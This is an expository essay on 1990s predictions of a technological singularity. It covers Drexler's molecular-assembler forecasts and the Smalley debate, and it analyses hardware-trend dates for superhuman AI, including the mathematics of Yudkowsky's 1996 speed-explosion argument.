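# Predictions of an imminent singularity drawn from small technical advances

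## What is the singularity, and who expected it in the 1990s?

The technological Singularity is a predicted point at which superhuman intelligence makes change too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Writers have forecast it since at least the 1960s, but they disagree about what it would involve. In the 1990s the idea was popular among transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. Its keenest supporters were the extropians, a libertarian and technologically optimistic branch of the movement. Some of them took single laboratory results (an atom moved by a microscope, a faster chip, a cloned sheep) as signs that a complete transformation of human life was only years away. Most of the early predicted dates passed without a Singularity, though many sceptics later underestimated how far artificial intelligence would advance.

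The word "singularity" is older than the movement. In a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technical progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann apparently had in mind more and more ordinary progress. Later writers made superhuman intelligence central to the idea, which then diverged into three versions.

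### Three meanings of one word

The first version is a feedback loop. The statistician I. J. Good described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which he drafted in 1963. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could do the same. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, in which AI improves AI and each round comes faster or goes further than the last. Good also thought that the step from human-level to superhuman machines would be cheap. He reasoned that a machine with ordinary intellect would be a waste of money, but that anyone able to build one could probably reach ultraintelligence at double the cost.

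Good wrote that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but his argument depends heavily on how much each generation of machines improves on the last, which he did not estimate when he stated it. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, machines can keep improving themselves without causing an explosion.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, focused less on the loop than on what people could know about its results. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so, very close links between computers and their users, and biological improvement of the human brain. Whichever came first, he argued, would mark a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He drew an analogy with animals,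 which adapt little faster than natural selection works, whereas people solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. Minds that ran such trials faster still would be roughly as far ahead of us as we are of animals. Vinge added that his fellow science-fiction writers had already found that their most careful extrapolations ended in something they could not describe.

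The strict form of this claim is that the future after superhuman intelligence is wholly unpredictable, because you would have to be as smart as a mind to know what it will do. Chess is the usual illustration, since nobody can predict the next move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, without playing at its level. But a spectator who can't predict any of the moves can still predict who will win, so the strict form seems too strong. The weaker claim that we can't predict the details is still serious.

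The third version, from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, rests on trends. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that each generation of technology provides the tools for making the next, so progress speeds up exponentially, and that success attracts more money, so the exponential growth rate itself rises. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles about every decade. From this he derived his best-known figure, some 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century "at today's rate". If the first decade brings 20 years' worth of progress, the next 40, the next 80 and so on, ten decades come to 20,460 years. The same series gives Kurzweil's other figure, a century's worth of progress in 25 years (20 plus 40 plus half of 80).

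Kurzweil's evidence is stronger for computers than for progress in general. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found the doubling time falling from three years to two and then to one, which anyone can check. The ten-year doubling he claimed for progress in general is harder to check, because progress has no such unit and the result depends on what one counts as a major shift. Kurzweil's Singularity is the stretch of the curve where growth becomes so steep that it looks like a break in history to unenhanced people, although mathematically the rates stay finite. In his later book *The Singularity is Near*, he placed that stretch before the middle of this century. Unlike Vinge, he thought people today can say meaningful things about life after the Singularity.

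The three versions overlap, and their authors borrowed from one another, but predicting one does not mean predicting the others. Good's explosion requires machines that can improve their own design. It could happen while chip prices stood still, and it leaves open how much of the outcome people could foresee. Vinge's limit on prediction requires only a mind well beyond ours, even if that mind never built a successor, though Vinge himself expected the runaway too. Kurzweil's acceleration requires the curves to keep rising, which they could do without a sudden loop of self-improvement or any loss of foresight.

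Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who came out of the extropian milieu, distinguished the same three schools. Yudkowsky (2007) called them the intelligence explosion, the event horizon and accelerating change, and observed that their modest claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI. That person is predicting what a strict believer in Vinge's event horizon says nobody can predict, and is also assuming that progress will keep to its old timetable after far faster minds have taken it over, which a believer in the intelligence explosion denies.

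The extropians added another meaning. According to Yudkowsky, their old list of frequently asked questions defined the Singularity as an inflection point, the time when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow. He complained that this was only a definition and contained no argument. It also makes predictions hard to check, because a peak in the rate of progress becomes visible only well after it has passed. When a 1990s writer predicts "the Singularity" by some year, readers therefore first need to establish which event the writer meant.

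### The extropians and their records

Max More and Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. Bell had coined the title as an opposite to entropy, the tendency of things to run down. More, born Max O'Connor in Bristol, had studied at Oxford and then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy. The two men later founded the Extropy Institute. *Next Steps* (2006), the Institute's letter announcing its closing, dates the founding to 1990, while Bostrom (2005), a history of transhumanism by a philosopher who took part in it, gives 1992. An email list, which the Institute dated to 1991, became the main meeting place. The Institute held five conferences before its board declared the mission "essentially completed" and shut it down in 2006.

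The Extropy Institute had about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people on its list when the British journalist Jim McClellan visited for the *Observer*, and its office was upstairs in More's apartment. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995) describes a pony-tailed 30-year-old who had already arranged to be frozen at death in the hope of later revival. More favored private ownership of the oceans and the air. According to *Extropy Institute Closes*, a report in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, the Institute had no official political philosophy, but many of its supporters were libertarians.

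The group later had more influence than its size would suggest. Robin Hanson, who became an economist, wrote about markets for betting on scientific questions and about what would follow if someone copied a human mind into a computer. The programmer Hal Finney and the computer scientist Nick Szabo, both now known for early work on digital currency, wrote for the magazine, as did the roboticist Hans Moravec and the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle. Nick Bostrom, the historian quoted above, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to make the subject more academic and to rid it of what some critics called "cultishness".

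Two related organisations were also important. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler made the case for molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build products atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. That same year, he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for it. Yudkowsky, who had joined the extropian discussions as a teenager, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000. He also started SL4, an email list for people who already took the Singularity seriously and wanted to argue about the details.

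These people made their predictions by email, under their names, with the date and often the minute attached, and much of the list traffic is still public. *Extropy* ran to 17 issues between 1988 and 1996, according to Reboil's *Extropy*, a wiki page that indexes its articles, and enthusiasts have put scans online. Vinge let anyone copy his 1993 paper in full. Some list members also deliberately saved copies of texts. In February 2001 one of them pasted a Kurzweil essay into a message to the list because, as Molloy (2001) explained in *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*, "You never know when these things might disappear from the Net". The precaution was sensible, because somebody has since edited the copy of *The Law of Accelerating Returns* on Kurzweil's website, which is headed January 2001 but refers to a magazine article that it dates to August 2004.

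The record is so complete that it preserves idle remarks alongside considered estimates, and Bostrom called the quality of the postings "varied (putting it mildly)". A reader looking for absurd dates will find some, but can learn little from them about how often such forecasts fail without also counting the cautious ones.

The list also had no common timetable. In a 1998 notice, *New address/phone, info update*, the Extropy Institute told prospective members that they "may hold diverse and sometimes conflicting ideas" about how to reach their shared ends. Bostrom reported that some transhumanists thought the Singularity likely, while others doubted that AI would ever bring any very sudden change. A date given by one member is therefore evidence of what that member expected, and calling it the extropians' prediction would require more evidence, such as a survey or several independent posts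 that agree.

### Milestones, dates and failed forecasts

At the meeting McClellan attended, the members were discussing plans for a cable news programme that would skip the usual disasters and report advances in knowledge, such as the genes discovered since last week or a powerful new computer chip. The plan reminded McClellan of Soviet bulletins on tractor production. The comparison is unkind, but the plan does reflect a habit of treating each technical advance as part of something much larger.

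Forecasts built on that habit have three parts: a milestone, which is a specific, demonstrated technical advance; a larger transformation that the forecaster infers from it; and a date. The milestone can be real and the transformation physically possible even if the date is wrong by decades. To infer the transformation from the milestone, a forecaster needs an argument about all the steps still missing. Setting a date also requires an argument about how quickly people will complete those steps, which enthusiasts often left out.

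The founding texts rely less on small technical advances than their readers' use of them might suggest. Good cited no breakthrough. He reasoned from a theory of how groups of brain cells store meaning and from rough counts of neurons, and he told readers plainly that he was speculating. Vinge relied on decades of steady improvement in hardware, a trend that no single chip could have established or refuted. Unlike most forecasters, he also said what he would expect to see if he were wrong. Computer hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because designers could not automate the growing complexity of their work.

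A forecast has failed if the outcome it named did not occur by the date it gave. In a clear case, Good's paper judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. Because he claimed only a better-than-even chance, the failure reflects less badly on his judgement than if he had been certain. A smaller forecast in the same paper is harder to excuse. He wrote that large computers would "surely" have reached a billion pulses per second by 1980, but the Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million.

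Some writers explored possibilities without predicting when they would happen, so critics can call their ideas physically impossible or badly argued, but not late. Hanson wrote essays on what would follow if minds could be copied. More told McClellan that he published only what seemed to him "within the bounds of scientific possibility", and that he and his friends were trying out ideas. Judging only dated predictions does favor vague writers, since someone can say "soon" for thirty years without missing a deadline. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar years, 2005 to 2030, and that period has not ended.

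## Why did moving single atoms lead to forecasts of nanotechnology by 2010?

Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described machines that would build almost any product from individual atoms. Three years later, physicists at IBM arranged single atoms into letters, and many of Drexler's readers took this as a sign that his machines were close. Around 1999 Yudkowsky guessed from such experiments and a graph of shrinking sizes that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. It did not, largely because the experiments had demonstrated only a small part of what Drexler's machines would have to do.

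### What an assembler would do

Drexler started from biology. Every living cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that follow instructions carried by RNA and link small molecules into proteins. *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006), the anniversary edition of his book, treats ribosomes as proof that programmable machines of molecular size are possible. He expected engineers to copy them in two stages. They would first design new proteins to serve as motors, bearings and arms, and then use these to build machines of tougher material that would keep working when dried, frozen or cooked.

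Some of the tougher machines would be assemblers. An assembler would use reactive molecules as tools to bond atoms to a workpiece, a few at a time, "in virtually any stable pattern". Chemists now call this mechanosynthesis. The machine controls where a bond forms by holding the molecules in position, whereas in ordinary chemistry they collide at random in a liquid. Drexler wrote that assemblers would let people build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", including more assemblers. Many readers remembered this as a machine that can make anything, but the technical survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that Drexler used "universal assembler" only in a section heading, and that he wrote elsewhere in the book that assemblers could not build everything that could exist.

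Copying mattered because atoms are so small. At a million atoms a second, a single assembler would need about 1.6 billion years to lay down one gram of carbon. Useful production would take an enormous number of assemblers, and the obvious way to get them was to have assemblers build more assemblers. Drexler imagined one that could copy itself in 1,000 seconds. At that rate, one machine could become about 68 billion after 36 doublings, which would take ten hours. In this scenario, the first assembler able to copy itself might be only a modest advance on the machine before it, yet its effects could spread across the world within days.

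If machines could multiply like this, goods would cost little more than their raw materials. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* described possible materials over 50 times stronger than steel of the same weight, and a possible 100-pound Cadillac. Chemistry World's *Viewing a bacterial flagellar motor in atomic detail* cites Drexler's claim that tiny robots would swim through the bloodstream, attacking viruses and clearing blood vessels.

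The same doubling could also end in catastrophe. In a passage archived by the Foresight Institute, Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Enthusiasts called this the gray goo problem, but the alarm spread well beyond them. Philip Ball recalls in *Techno-pipe dreams* that Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, called in 2000 for limits on technologies that were too dangerous to develop. Drexler had said from the start that assemblers would allow people "to remake our world or destroy it", and anyone who accepted his account of copying had little reason to expect an outcome in between.

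Drexler later dropped the tiny replicators. In his 2006 preface, he called that approach "needlessly complex and inefficient" and preferred the desktop factories he had analysed in a technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992). He estimated that a 10-kilogram factory could make 10 kilograms of products in hours or less. This change makes an accidental plague of replicators much less plausible, but it does less to rule out deliberate weapons, or very fast growth if one factory could build another.

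### What the experiments showed

The first chapter of *Engines* relies on genetic engineering and protein chemistry. It was mostly other people who used microscopes as the main evidence that assemblers were near.

Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer, physicists at IBM's Zurich laboratory, built the scanning tunnelling microscope in 1981. It moves a very sharp metal tip across a conducting surface, less than a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) away. A small current leaks across the gap and falls steeply as the gap widens, so the operator can map single atoms by recording the current. The microscope was built to make images. Assemblers would also need chemical tools and some way of working in enormous numbers, whereas this instrument had one tip and took up much of a laboratory bench.

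In 1989, Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM used the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope to drag 35 xenon atoms across a nickel crystal until they spelled the company's name. They worked at about four degrees above absolute zero. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so the atoms slid easily but did not bond to one another. The letters were a flat pattern that would have fallen apart on warming. The experiment showed that people could position single atoms, but an assembler would also have needed to fasten them in place and build upwards.

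According to Time's *The Engines of Creation*, the logo brought nanotechnology out of the basements of Drexler's "feverish acolytes" and into research laboratories. Drexler, however, wrote that many scientists already working on thin coatings, small particles and advanced transistors found that interest in their work multiplied when they called it nanotechnology. Readers who saw the word in the news more often each year could easily conclude that assemblers were getting closer, even though much of the growth was in other fields.

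Yudkowsky also cited "Atomic Force Probes", which measure the force between a tip and a surface, and which had recently formed bonds between atoms. He was probably referring to a result that Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho of Cornell University published in 1999, although they used a tunnelling microscope. They picked up a carbon monoxide molecule, carried it to an iron atom on a silver surface and made the two bond. This came closer to Drexler's proposal than the xenon letters did, because the experimenters chose both the place and the reaction. But they made only one kind of bond, in a vacuum at very low temperature. An assembler would have to carry out long sequences of different reactions in three dimensions, with very few errors, and reload its tools after each reaction.

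Physicists call a quantum dot an "artificial atom". It is a tiny region of semiconductor that traps electrons so tightly that they can hold only certain energies, as they do around a natural atom. Physicists can change those energies by changing the shape of the trap, hence the remark Yudkowsky quoted about "long, thin atoms and big, round atoms". A typical dot contains thousands or even millions of ordinary atoms. Its makers use chip-making methods or bulk chemistry and do not place the atoms one by one, so the artificial atom was not a step towards an assembler.

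### From a size trend to "no later than 2010"

Yudkowsky was 17 when he announced his essay "Staring Into The Singularity" by email in November 1996, in a message headed *Sites* (1996). He kept revising it, and a web listing dates Yudkowsky (2001), *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, to May 2001. The nanotechnology passage dates from about 1999, when he was around 20. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, quotes it at length, with some cuts. The argument runs roughly like this:

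1. Machines can already produce any DNA sequence, and biologists know how to turn any DNA sequence into a protein. Atomic probes can put single atoms anywhere and have begun to form bonds.
2. Only knowledge is missing. With a time machine, people could fetch the design of a suitable protein from the future, in a file of only 100K. The protein would build a device, and the device would deliver nanotechnology overnight.
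3. On a graph of the smallest size of material that people can manipulate, the line reaches the atomic scale in about 2035.
4. That projection came before the scanning tunnelling microscope and the xenon letters, so progress is ahead of it. The artificial atom has already made molecular nanotechnology obsolete "in a sense", which is "the surest sign that nanotech is just around the corner".
5. Drexler is now giving a ballpark figure of 2013. Yudkowsky's own guess is "no later than 2010".

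The time machine example leaves out most of the difficulty. Drexler had already explained in 1986 that cells would make any protein biochemists could design, but that biochemists did not know how to design chains that would fold into the right shape. The missing 100K might fit on a floppy disk, but we can't infer from its size how long people will take to work it out, and working it out was all of the remaining research.

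The graph was also weak evidence. Yudkowsky gave the date 2035 from memory because the web page had vanished. In a March 2000 letter to the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, he put the date on the "famous" graph at 2040 and mocked it, writing "yeah, right! Have you read the news lately?" A bigger problem is that such a graph measures only size. If handling matter at the atomic scale were enough for nanotechnology, nanotechnology should have followed soon after the xenon letters, and a decade later it had not. Yudkowsky took the early arrival at the atomic scale as a reason to expect nanotechnology sooner, but it was at least as good a reason to doubt that the graph tracked progress toward nanotechnology.

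He also did not say how many years each laboratory result should take off the forecast. He moved the date from 2035 to 2010 without any calculation, relying in part on an artificial atom, which belongs to a different field, and on a figure from Drexler that he introduced with "I believe". If nobody also counts the steps on which there has been no news, news of this kind can only shorten a forecast.

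*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set 2010 as the target for building a smarter-than-human AI, and preferred 2005, because Yudkowsky wanted superhuman intelligence to arrive before nanotechnology. He thought nanotechnology was powerful enough to destroy the planet and its deliberate misuse a "virtual certainty". He described this as a race between "superweapons and superintelligence", a phrase he borrowed from Mitchell Porter. He argued that civilisation would keep changing until it reached one of two stable states, superintelligence or extinction, and his best guess was that it would reach one of them soon.

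Yudkowsky had been less worried a few years earlier. In a November 1996 message titled *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, he told a correspondent that the era of merely human intelligence would be long gone before nanotechnology became familiar. He now calls everything he wrote in or before 2002 obsolete, though people still argue about how much it should count against him.

### Other dates, from Drexler and his admirers

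Drexler's own published range was much wider. He wrote in 1986 that these developments would "sweep the world within ten to fifty years" (1996 to 2036). In a passage on why readers should not simply wait and see, he explained the range as the expected lifetimes of "ourselves or our families", and he did not derive it from anything. A later post, *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, reports that he predicted assemblers in 30 years, which would have meant 2016, the middle of that range.

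He does not seem to have become more confident as researchers reached more milestones. The blog Idle Words (2003) reported on a talk in which he discussed a machine that could build anything and would be possible "within perhaps the next fifty years". If the blogger paraphrased him correctly, the latest date in his range had moved from 2036 to 2053. The figure of 2013 that Yudkowsky attributed to him fits the 1986 range, but it sounds much more precise than anything in the book.

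Others were bolder. In an endorsement printed at the front of the 2006 edition, Kurzweil wrote that he could "see clearly the roadmap over the next couple of decades", or until about 2026, to the full realisation of Drexler's concept. In 2005 the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies circulated a piece whose writers declined to say when, if ever, a machine would match human thought, because they were not experts on that. They said they were experts on nanotechnology, and felt "safe in stating" that general-purpose molecular manufacturing was likely. MIT Technology Review reported that a company, Zyvex, had set out to build the assembler itself.

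Some of this confidence came from the setting in which nanotechnology was discussed. Foresight's first conference, in October 1989, drew about 150 people, and more than half of the talks were about policy, the theory of computation, social consequences or Drexler's ideas. *Whole Earth Review* later printed *Nanotechnology Critique* (Garfinkel and Drexler, 1990), a debate between a science journalist and Drexler. According to its introduction, public discussion had so far taken the technology's arrival for granted, and critiques of the science had been "nonexistent".

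The historian W. Patrick McCray, in *California Dreamin'*, calls people like Drexler "visioneers" because they backed their visions with detailed engineering studies. He writes that they asked whether a technology was possible, but rarely whether it was commercially feasible or needed. Whether a technology is possible is a good question, and Drexler worked on it seriously. But work on whether physics permits a machine can't establish when someone will build it, and a careful study of possibility can easily make a date seem credible when nobody has worked it out.

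### Drexler against Smalley

Drexler and Richard Smalley of Rice University argued publicly about whether an assembler was possible at all. Smalley, who argued that it was not, had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the football-shaped carbon molecule C60 and was himself a leading promoter of nanotechnology. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced their exchange of letters in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*.

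Smalley had made two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. The first, the "fat fingers" problem, was that the manipulators would not fit. All the neighbouring atoms matter when a bond forms, so a machine in full control of the reaction would need many manipulators in a space about a nanometre across, and manipulators are made of atoms too. The second, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom might bond to the manipulator and could not then be released.

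Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes have none, and they build molecules reliably by holding reactive parts together in the right position. Smalley wrote that enzymes work in water, and that an assembler that worked in water could not make the many materials that water spoils, such as crystalline silicon. He asked Drexler what chemistry an assembler would use without water. Drexler answered that his factories would be dry and would press reactive molecules together mechanically, and that the choice and position of the molecules would determine the product. Smalley thought this naive, arguing that pushing two molecules together produces some reaction, but often not the one you want. He also accused Drexler of frightening children with stories about self-replicating robots.

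Smalley's objection to the fingers was weak, because they came from a popular picture of nanotechnology more than from Drexler's designs. His question about chemistry was better, because Drexler could offer calculations for particular reactions but no laboratory demonstration of the general method. The Times Higher Education review *Drexler* had made a similar complaint about "cavalier chemistry", while granting that parts of the vision would probably happen.

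Drexler thinks he won the exchange. He says it showed that Smalley had refuted only absurd ideas from the popular press. He also welcomed a 2006 review by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. By his account, the committee said that error rates, speeds and efficiencies could be calculated in theory "but not predicted with confidence", and called for experiments. That falls short of an endorsement, but it treats the proposal as a scientific question.

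Part of the trouble was that the two sides often argued about different machines. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* lists the physicist Richard Jones and the Royal Society among the other critics, and reports Drexler's view that they had misunderstood him. He told GiveWell that even the phrase "atom by atom" was an inaccurate popularisation. In notes of a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2015), he separated the claims in *Engines* from those in *Nanosystems* and those of other enthusiasts, because criticism of one could look like criticism of all three. The distinction is fair, but the people who made forecasts in the 1990s mostly had *Engines* in mind.

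### Where atomically precise manufacturing stands in 2026

Nobody has built an assembler. The nearest thing to one of its basic operations appeared in May 2026, in a preprint from the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies. Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) reports that the researchers used molecules as tools, with a pair of carbon atoms built into each. They moved a molecule towards a prepared site on silicon, adjusting its approach in steps of 50 picometres, less than half the distance between the two carbon atoms. The pair bonded to the silicon and broke away from the tool as the researchers pulled the tool back.

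They repeated this to place nine pairs, 18 atoms in all, in the shape of an X. They also extended existing carbon structures by forming new carbon–carbon bonds, and made a four-carbon structure that nobody had reported before. Earlier methods had relied on molecules landing and reacting at random. If the result holds up, the sticky-fingers objection does not apply to this reaction, because the tool releases the atoms. Damian Allis, one of the researchers, said he had been working on the theory for over 22 years. The experiments took place at four degrees above absolute zero, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

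The news soon reached the successors of the old extropian list. Clark (2026), in *The biggest advance in Nanotechnology in decades*, told them that it proved the sceptics wrong, citing an assessment that Google's Gemini chatbot had written for him. Gemini gave a success rate of 93% per bond, which would be remarkable for such an experiment but is far too low for manufacturing. At that rate, nine placements in a row would succeed about half the time, and 100 in a row about once in 1,400 tries. Drexler's standard of comparison was the machinery that copies DNA in some cells, which makes less than one error in 100 billion operations. The assessment also listed the slow pace of a single tip, the extreme cold and the need to recharge spent tools. Self-copying was meant to solve the first of these problems, but nothing in the experiment copies itself.

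Molecular engineering has meanwhile advanced a long way by other routes. By 2006 Drexler could cite million-atom structures that researchers had folded out of DNA, and new proteins that took weeks to design and make. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, was won over by *Engines* around 1990 and keeps a web page called *Nanotechnology* (1995). He wrote in 2004 that he no longer believed in the coming upheaval, and added in July 2026 that even people inspired by Drexler had ended up with technology that was "wet, stochastic and dirty". He still thinks the book was serious speculation and that real nanotechnology might have come later without it. So far the protein part of Drexler's path has gone much better than the part in which rigid machines take over.

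Drexler blames politics for some of the delay. He says the organisers of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the large US research programme launched in 2001, spent "not one dime" on molecular manufacturing because they wanted to escape the gray goo stories. More money might well have produced the carbon experiment sooner. But forecasters should say when a forecast depends on funding, and in 1986 Drexler had described the arrival of assemblers as "almost inevitable", driven by competition between nations and companies. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* recalls its writer's earlier claim, which he no longer believes, that nanotechnology would probably exist by now if the United States had feared in 2001 that al-Qaeda was working on it.

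Clark wrote that he had wondered for years whether AI or nanotechnology would come first. About four years ago, he decided it would be AI.

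## How did faster computers become dates for superhuman AI?

Computers became faster at a fairly steady rate for most of the twentieth century, so AI forecasters had a trend to extend, which nanotechnology enthusiasts lacked. The forecasters could estimate how much computing a human brain does and use the trend to calculate when a machine would match it. In 1996 Yudkowsky used this method to predict 2021, and argued that progress would then accelerate until, four years later, its speed had no limit. Other members of the extropian list named 2004 and 2006. The method works fairly well for hardware, but superhuman AI also needs software that can think, and the forecasters had no comparable trend for that.

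### How much computing does a brain do?

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made an estimate of the brain's computing power that list members later used. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) started from the retina, the layers of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement, and robot vision software already did the same. Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion computations a second, the power of an average supercomputer at the time, to do this as well and as fast as the eye. He scaled this up to the whole brain and got ten trillion computations a second, the power of ten thousand such supercomputers.

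Moravec estimated that computers had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, or doubling every two years. At that rate, a ten-thousandfold gap would close in about 27 years, so a supercomputer would match the brain in about 2020. Moravec allowed more time, writing that the hardware should be powerful enough in less than fifty years.

The retina is a good place to start because the competing programs exist and anyone can time them. Extending the figure to the rest of the brain is riskier, since it assumes that the parts we use for language or planning do about as much useful computing, for their size, as the retina does. Moravec later changed the multiplier. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), an extract from his next book, takes the brain to be 100,000 times larger than the retina and estimates its speed at a hundred trillion instructions a second, ten times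 his earlier figure. If computer speeds double every two years, this delays the date when computers match the brain by less than seven years. The method can tolerate errors of that size, but people on the extropian list disagreed by far more.

The predicted date also depends on the assumed doubling time. Bostrom used the same method in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), but he put the doubling time at 18 months and thought the latest figures might support 12. A thousandfold improvement takes twenty years if speed doubles every two years, fifteen if it doubles every 18 months, and ten if it doubles every year.

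Moravec himself raised the obvious objection that a computer as powerful as a brain does nothing intelligent without the right program. He thought that copying nervous systems was very slow work, and that conventional AI had solved about a millionth of the problem. He put his hopes in robotics, which would add abilities to machines a few at a time, much as evolution had done with animals. He expected robots with roughly the abilities of reptiles in 2000–2010, mammals in 2010–2020, primates in 2020–2030 and people in 2030–2040.

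On this schedule, by 2025 factory supercomputers would have ten times the computing power he estimated for the brain in 1993, years before any robot could reason like a person. So he did not think enough hardware would automatically produce a mind. But he dated each generation of robots by when a robot could carry a fast enough computer, and he gave no separate estimate of how long the programming would take.

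In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered hardware trends a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive. He read the history of AI as evidence that software was the biggest bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He took the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously and thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

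### Yudkowsky's calculation

Yudkowsky added a feedback loop to the hardware comparison in "Staring Into The Singularity", the essay that also contained his nanotechnology forecast. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, copied the passage onto her blog. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Computing speed doubles every two years.
2. It doubles because people work on it, so the rule should really be every two years of work.
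3. Once AIs do the work, the two years are "subjective", meaning two years as the AIs experience them.
4. Two years after AIs reach human equivalence, their speed doubles. They now get through two subjective years in one calendar year, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, then three months, then six weeks.
5. Current computing speeds, the current doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power "match" in 2021.

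Each interval is half as long as the one before, so the whole endless series adds up to a finite time:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The machines are twice as fast after two years, four times as fast after three, and eight times as fast after three and a half. At each doubling, *t* years after the start, they run 4/(4 − *t*) times as fast as they did at first, so their speed grows without limit as *t* approaches four. Ordinary exponential growth gives a finite speed at every date. Mathematicians call a point where a quantity goes to infinity a singularity, so the term is literal here.

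Chalmers calls this process a "speed explosion" and credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. It differs from Good's intelligence explosion because a machine can become faster without becoming more intelligent. Chalmers showed how the two might combine. If each generation were 10% more intelligent as well as twice as fast, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within the same four years. He acknowledged that the laws of physics rule out a literal infinity, but thought human brains were unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits.

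The date is slightly ambiguous. If 2021 is when the hardware matches the brain, the four years end in 2025, but Chalmers describes the essay as a prediction of a singularity by 2021. Yudkowsky ended the passage by saying he would like to do it sooner.

### What the four years leave out

The sum is correct, but it depends on three assumptions. The first is that a computer designer who thinks twice as fast makes progress twice as fast. This is true only if each doubling takes the same amount of work as the last. If each takes *r* times as much work, each calendar interval is *r*/2 times as long as the one before, instead of half as long. If *r* is 1.5, the series adds up to eight years. If *r* is 2, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, and computers keep doubling every two years, as before. If *r* is above 2, progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting faster.

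Yudkowsky's calculation sets *r* at 1. He later gave this assumption much more attention. His essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* asks how much Moore's law would speed up if Intel's engineers had computers from about ten years in the future. He admitted that he could not answer because he did not work there. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report he wrote for his institute, identifies the main issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much ability a mind gains when it uses its existing ability to improve itself. The 1996 calculation had assumed a value for roughly this quantity.

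The calculation also assumes that hardware is enough. The series starts when AIs reach human equivalence, but the year 2021 comes from comparing hardware alone. If the software arrives twenty years after the hardware, the series starts twenty years late. Even with the software, one machine equal to one brain could replace only one engineer. Progress would depend on the speed of AIs only if there were enough of them to take over the industry's work.

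Finally, Yudkowsky left no room for delays that fast thinking cannot shorten. Engineers have to build factories, make test chips and wait for the results of experiments. Suppose that some fixed part of every doubling, *d* years, goes on such things. If the first doubling still takes two years, the *n*th takes

(2 − *d*)/2ⁿ⁻¹ + *d* years.

The first term keeps halving, but the second stays the same, and adding *d* again and again gives a total that grows without limit. The speed therefore never becomes infinite, and the doubling time settles down at *d*. Even short delays change the result:

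| Fixed delay in each doubling | Years until 1,000 times faster | Years until 1,000,000 times faster | Final doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 | Shrinks to zero |
| One month | 4.7 | 5.5 | One month |
| Six months | 8.0 | 13.0 | Six months |
| One year | 12.0 | 22.0 | One year |
| Two years (AI speeds nothing up) | 20.0 | 40.0 | Two years |

With a six-month delay there is no singularity in the mathematical sense, but computers still become four times as fast every year, an astonishing rate. A fixed delay therefore fully answers the claim about infinity but only partly answers the claim about very fast change. Someone defending Yudkowsky could argue that faster minds might also find ways around slow factories, but the forecast would then depend on how inventive those minds were, which can't be inferred from the doubling of computer speeds.

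The trend also had to last long enough. Vinge's dates relied on it too, and he expected new technologies to take over as old ones levelled off, as the writer Damien Broderick explained in *Excerpts from The Spike* (2001).

### Hanson's questions for Vinge

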